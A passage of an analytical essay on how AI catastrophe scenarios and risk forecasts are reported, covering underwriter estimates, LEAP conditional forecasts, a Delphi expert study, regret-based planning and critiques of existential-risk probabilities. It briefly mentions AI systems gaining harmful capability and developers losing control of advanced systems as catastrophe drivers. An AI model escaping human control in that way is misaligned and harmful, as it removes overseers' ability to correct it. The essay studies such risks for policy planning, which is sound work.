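A plain scenario set is cheap to produce, easy to remember and shows how one event could lead to another. People who helped to write it know what it leaves out, but other readers can't tell whether the writers thought a missing catastrophe was impossible, too unlikely to include or outside their remit. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scenarios without estimates also can't support real trade-offs. For example, a minister can't use four stories about AI to decide whether to spend the next £100 million on retraining workers or on protecting the power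 grid.

The simplest fix is to require every set of scenarios to include a catastrophe, even if all the writers think it unlikely. The rule needs a threshold for catastrophe, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, and the scenario has to continue until it reaches that threshold. The Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario would fail this test, because its main story ends in 2030, before the AI system does the severe harm it has become capable of.

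One scenario can't represent every catastrophe, though. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's forecasters how AI might kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower. A set of scenarios whose only catastrophe is a loss of control could therefore leave a hospital unprepared for a long power cut after a cyberattack. Writers can reduce this problem by choosing a catastrophe with effects that several causes could produce, such as the loss of electricity and clean water.

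Some readers will also give the fifth scenario a fifth of the probability. A label such as "much less likely than the other four" would prevent the largest overestimates without requiring a number.

### Pairing stories with underwriters' estimates

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to put numbers on such stories. One team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes, then insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do.

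The proposal builds on an exercise the US government already runs. Under a law on terrorism insurance, insurers have to estimate their losses from an invented attack. In one recent exercise, a car bomb scatters radioactive material from a street corner in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The text gave the wind direction and the neighbourhoods in its path, so each insurer could look up the buildings and workers it covered there and estimate its losses, even though no such attack had ever happened.

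For AI, an agency would write a story and send it to the underwriters, who would also watch real events and revise their estimates. The agency would then combine the estimates, publish them with the story and start on the next story. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that only God knows about. Each new story moves an event from the third group to the second.

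They want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the *Lucretius problem*, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. In the basic version of their model, the total loss over a period *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of catastrophes in that period and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes occur at an average rate of *λ* a year and cost *ξ* on average, the expected loss is *λ* × *ξ* a year.

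In an invented example, AI failures have happened once every ten years and cost $1 billion each, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. Underwriters then read a story about a kind of failure nobody has seen, and estimate that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion. That adds $500 million a year to the expected loss, so an estimate based only on past failures would have missed five sixths of the total.

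Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. This seems wise, since someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is probably a poor judge of how likely it is. They also expect the method to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters can give an implausible story a very low probability.

Estimating that probability is the hardest part. In the Atlanta exercise, the insurers mainly estimated losses, which they could do from their own policies. They have no comparable records of AI catastrophes. A detailed scenario makes losses easier to estimate but makes the probability harder to interpret. A bomb on that corner on that morning has practically no chance of happening, so the underwriters have to decide how wide a class of attacks the scenario represents. If one counts any radiological attack in Atlanta and another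 counts any in the United States, their figures can't be meaningfully averaged.

### Weights and conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that a particular scenario occurs. With a weight for each scenario, readers can combine these forecasts into an overall risk:

total risk = the sum, over all scenarios, of weight × risk in that scenario.

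LEAP's forecasts provide almost everything this needs. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the risk that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, under both slow and rapid progress. The table shows their median answers. The last column applies the weights from LEAP's 2025 survey, which were 28% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Weighted total |
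|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 3.8% to 7.8% |

The totals are ranges because the published medians cover only slow and rapid progress. If *m* is the risk by 2100 under moderate progress, the total is

28% × 2% + 49% × *m* + 23% × 10% = 2.86% + 0.49 × *m*.

Setting *m* to 2% gives 3.8%, and setting it to 10% gives 7.8%. We can reasonably assume that *m* lies between these values, because optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first prompt governments to impose protective rules.

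The panel also forecast catastrophes of this size from any cause. The median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%. A national risk office can use these figures to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which it couldn't do with a story alone.

The weighted total is only approximate, partly because medians don't combine exactly. An invented panel of three shows how large the error from combining medians can be. In this example, a catastrophe can happen only if progress is rapid, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

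| Panellist (invented) | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if progress is rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Chloe | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Median of the column | 20% | 10% | 6% |

Multiplying the median chance of rapid progress by the median risk gives 2%, a third of the median overall risk. LEAP's organisers could avoid this error by calculating each panellist's total before taking the median.

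The weights are doubtful too, because they are predicted shares of a vote on which scenario is "best matching", not probabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the probabilities economists gave to very similar scenarios, which were 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. Using these as the weights with LEAP's risks gives a total risk of 3.1% to 6.9% by 2100, so replacing the weights changes the total less than the uncertainty about *m* does.

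Timing may matter more, because LEAP's panellists gave the weights in mid-2025 and the risks in May and June 2026, and their expectations of AI rose in between. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average level experts expected AI to reach by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale of technological impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. If the weights were now 10% for slow progress, 40% for moderate and 50% for rapid (invented numbers), the total would be 6.0% to 9.2%.

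A reader could also mistake the difference between 2% and 10% for the effect of slowing AI down. Karger and colleagues warn that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from slower ones in other ways. For example, progress might be rapid because governments are already in an arms race. To estimate what a policy would achieve, forecasters have to condition on the policy itself. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, since an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

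Good conditional forecasts are expensive. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for a survey that took about eight hours on average. They contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished. They also checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that the conditional forecasts were consistent with the overall ones. They gave people whose answers failed a chance to correct them.

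Their results show another weakness of defining scenarios by the speed of progress. The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of catastrophe, most of the disagreement is within each scenario, and reporting only a median for each one hides it.

### Full distributions and the spread of opinion

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, revising their answers after reading one another's reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes one with 272 experts from 37 countries, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies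 take "pragmatic" precautions that are worth their cost. Between rounds, the researchers showed them charts of everyone's answers and reasons. In all, 214 experts completed the three rounds, and between 34 and 163 rated each risk.

The researchers published the panel's average distribution for each risk. The table gives four of the five that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic precautions |
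|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Average severity is a poor guide to the tail. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both score 3.49, about midway between "substantial" harm, such as up to 99 casualties, and "severe" harm. But under business as usual, dangerous capabilities are about five percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe. A report that gave only the severity scores would hide this difference and the one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

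In the experts' estimates, precautions cut the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to five, though all 24 still had at least a 5% chance. The drop is hard to interpret because the researchers described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

These percentages refer to a much milder threshold than LEAP's. The top level starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses and has no upper limit. It also includes harms such as "authoritarian lock-in", which the researchers admit may be worse than a million deaths. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe could therefore come almost entirely from very expensive cyberattacks, or it could include a real chance of extinction. In earlier forecasting tournaments with a threshold of around 800 million deaths, estimates were only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A future study could keep the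 worst outcomes distinct by splitting the top level at, say, 10 million and 800 million deaths.

The format can also make the danger look larger than the experts think it is. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, puts the 18 risks at the top of its findings, and readers may add them up. With 18 risks that each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The researchers didn't ask about the combined probability and warn against inferring that it is high. They also note that experts may be especially worried about their own fields, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

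An average distribution doesn't show how much the experts disagree. The 21.5% average has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which measures only the uncertainty about the average, though readers could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. The researchers found that experts disagreed most about the tails, so the spread of individual answers should appear beside each average. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, shows each risk as a single point but lets readers open the distribution behind it.

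Across the LEAP questions that asked for ranges, Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variation came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. A chart of one typical expert's range would therefore leave out roughly half of the variation.

Pooled distributions can also show a tail that medians hide. Karger and colleagues report that, if AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. The economists' pooled distribution gives roughly a one-in-seven chance that the figure falls below 45%.

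The pooling method and the analysts' cut-offs both affect this tail. For economic growth in 2050 under rapid progress, the median of the economists' 90th percentiles is 7.0% a year, while the 90th percentile of their pooled distribution is 8.4%. Karger and colleagues also capped the pooled distributions at 10% growth so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate, though some experts expected much higher growth. A published curve should show where such a cap lies and how much probability is placed at it, as theirs does.

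### Planning without probabilities

Stress tests and robust decision methods avoid arguments over probabilities. Planners list a range of futures, including extreme ones, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in all of them. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, lean towards this approach, advising planners to concentrate on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging" instead of debating precise probabilities. They still find some forecasts informative, such as those of trends in computing power and investment.

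One method minimises *regret*, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future.

| Plan (invented costs, $ billion) | Steady growth | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 500 | 450 |
| Build backup power and water systems | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Ban AI from vital services | 200 | 50 | 200 |

The backup systems have the smallest maximum regret, and the planners could choose them without stating a probability. But if the planners had left the catastrophe off the list, doing nothing would have had the smallest maximum regret. Robust methods therefore depend on including the tail in the scenario set as much as any other format does.

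They can also give a remote future too much influence. Suppose the backup systems work so badly that a catastrophe costs $400 billion even with them. The largest regret for the backup systems rises to $350 billion, and the method now recommends the ban. The ban has the lowest average cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 36%, but the method recommends it even if the chance is one in a million, as long as the catastrophe is on the list. So the planners are in effect judging probability when they decide which futures are plausible enough to list.

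Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with *deterministic* requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the failure is. A regulator might require that a reactor stay cool after any single pump breaks. Developers can't yet give comparable guarantees for AI, because a model's inner workings come from training and aren't designed part by part. For now, a stress test of AI can examine how well hospitals and power grids would cope, but it can't guarantee how the AI itself will behave.

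Planners who don't want to rely on a forecast can also agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume slow progress. The first may happen soon. If the time horizon of AI systems keeps growing at the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI systems will complete two-week projects (80 hours of work) about half the time by around May 2027. An agency that reviews its plans once a year could easily be late to revise them.

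### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Car insurers can count past accidents, but nobody has lost control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero.

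In their view, a good track record is little reason to trust someone's estimates of rare risks, because in practice scoring can't detect people who overestimate them. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that showing the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

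Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and concern about existential risk is common among forecasters. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

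These are good reasons not to treat LEAP's 10% or the Delphi panel's 21.5% as measurements. But a ministry that plans from scenarios that leave out a catastrophe will probably spend nothing on preventing or surviving one, much as if it had put the chance at zero. Zero is more extreme than most of the experts would defend, and the ministry would have adopted it without giving a reason. A reader who commented on the essay argued that if the estimates are so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, and that a policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

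Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. An official can't follow this advice without knowing the range. They also set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they were answering people who use high estimates to justify restrictions, and they think the burden of proof lies with those people. That reason for considering only one direction of error doesn't apply to a report that describes what experts believe, because such a report doesn't restrict anyone.

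They want forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing. They object most to surveys that report only a combined number. Many people who take the risk more seriously than they do agree with them on that point.

Another commenter pointed out that it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. An astronomer, by contrast, can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. Two experts could give 1% and 10% for AI risk because one assumes much more safety work than the other. A question about catastrophe should therefore specify which precautions forecasters should assume, in more detail than the Delphi study did.

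### Four checks a report can publish

Authors using any format can help readers judge how much of the tail is missing by publishing the probability that events will fit none of their scenarios. They can ask each forecaster for this probability. Each scenario then needs limits, such as a maximum number of deaths. If forecasters only have to pick the closest match, every future fits one of the scenarios and the probability is always zero.

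The outcomes that a set of scenarios leaves out can be unlikely and still account for most of the expected harm. In the invented ministry report at the start, the four scenarios left only 1% of the probability uncovered, but that 1% accounted for more than 99% of the expected deaths. Authors who have estimates of harm should also publish the share that comes from uncovered outcomes. They should test the wording of the question they ask forecasters, who will probably give a higher figure for the uncovered probability if the question lists examples of what the scenarios omit.

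Authors can also name the most extreme outcome they removed and explain why. They might have thought it too unlikely, merged it with something milder, or dropped it because it would happen after the scenarios end. Readers who learn that a catastrophe was merged into "severe disruption" can look for it there, while those who learn that it falls after 2030 know to return to it later. Authors will need to record what they remove from the first draft onwards, since a year later few people will remember what an early workshop discarded.

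A third check is to print the mean beside the median. On the invented panel of ten whose answers ran from 0.1% to 50%, the mean was 8.3% and the median 1.5%. A gap that wide shows readers that a few people are much more worried than the rest, and the authors should ask those people why before publishing.

The last check is to include any minority view in the words of those who hold it. The authors should decide in advance how many people must hold a view for it to be included, perhaps a tenth of the panel, so that they can't leave one out because they dislike it. They should also state how many people hold it, or readers may think that the panel was evenly split.

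All four checks fit into a short note. If the panel of ten had been the ministry's, the note might read:

> Our four scenarios end in 2030 and leave out futures in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The panel's mean probability for these futures is 8.3% and its median is 1.5%. Eight of the ten members gave 5% or less. The other two gave 20% and 50% because they expect developers to lose control of advanced systems, and they explain why in Annex B.

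The ministry could test the note by giving it to half of the report's readers and asking everyone afterwards how likely the panel thought the catastrophe was.
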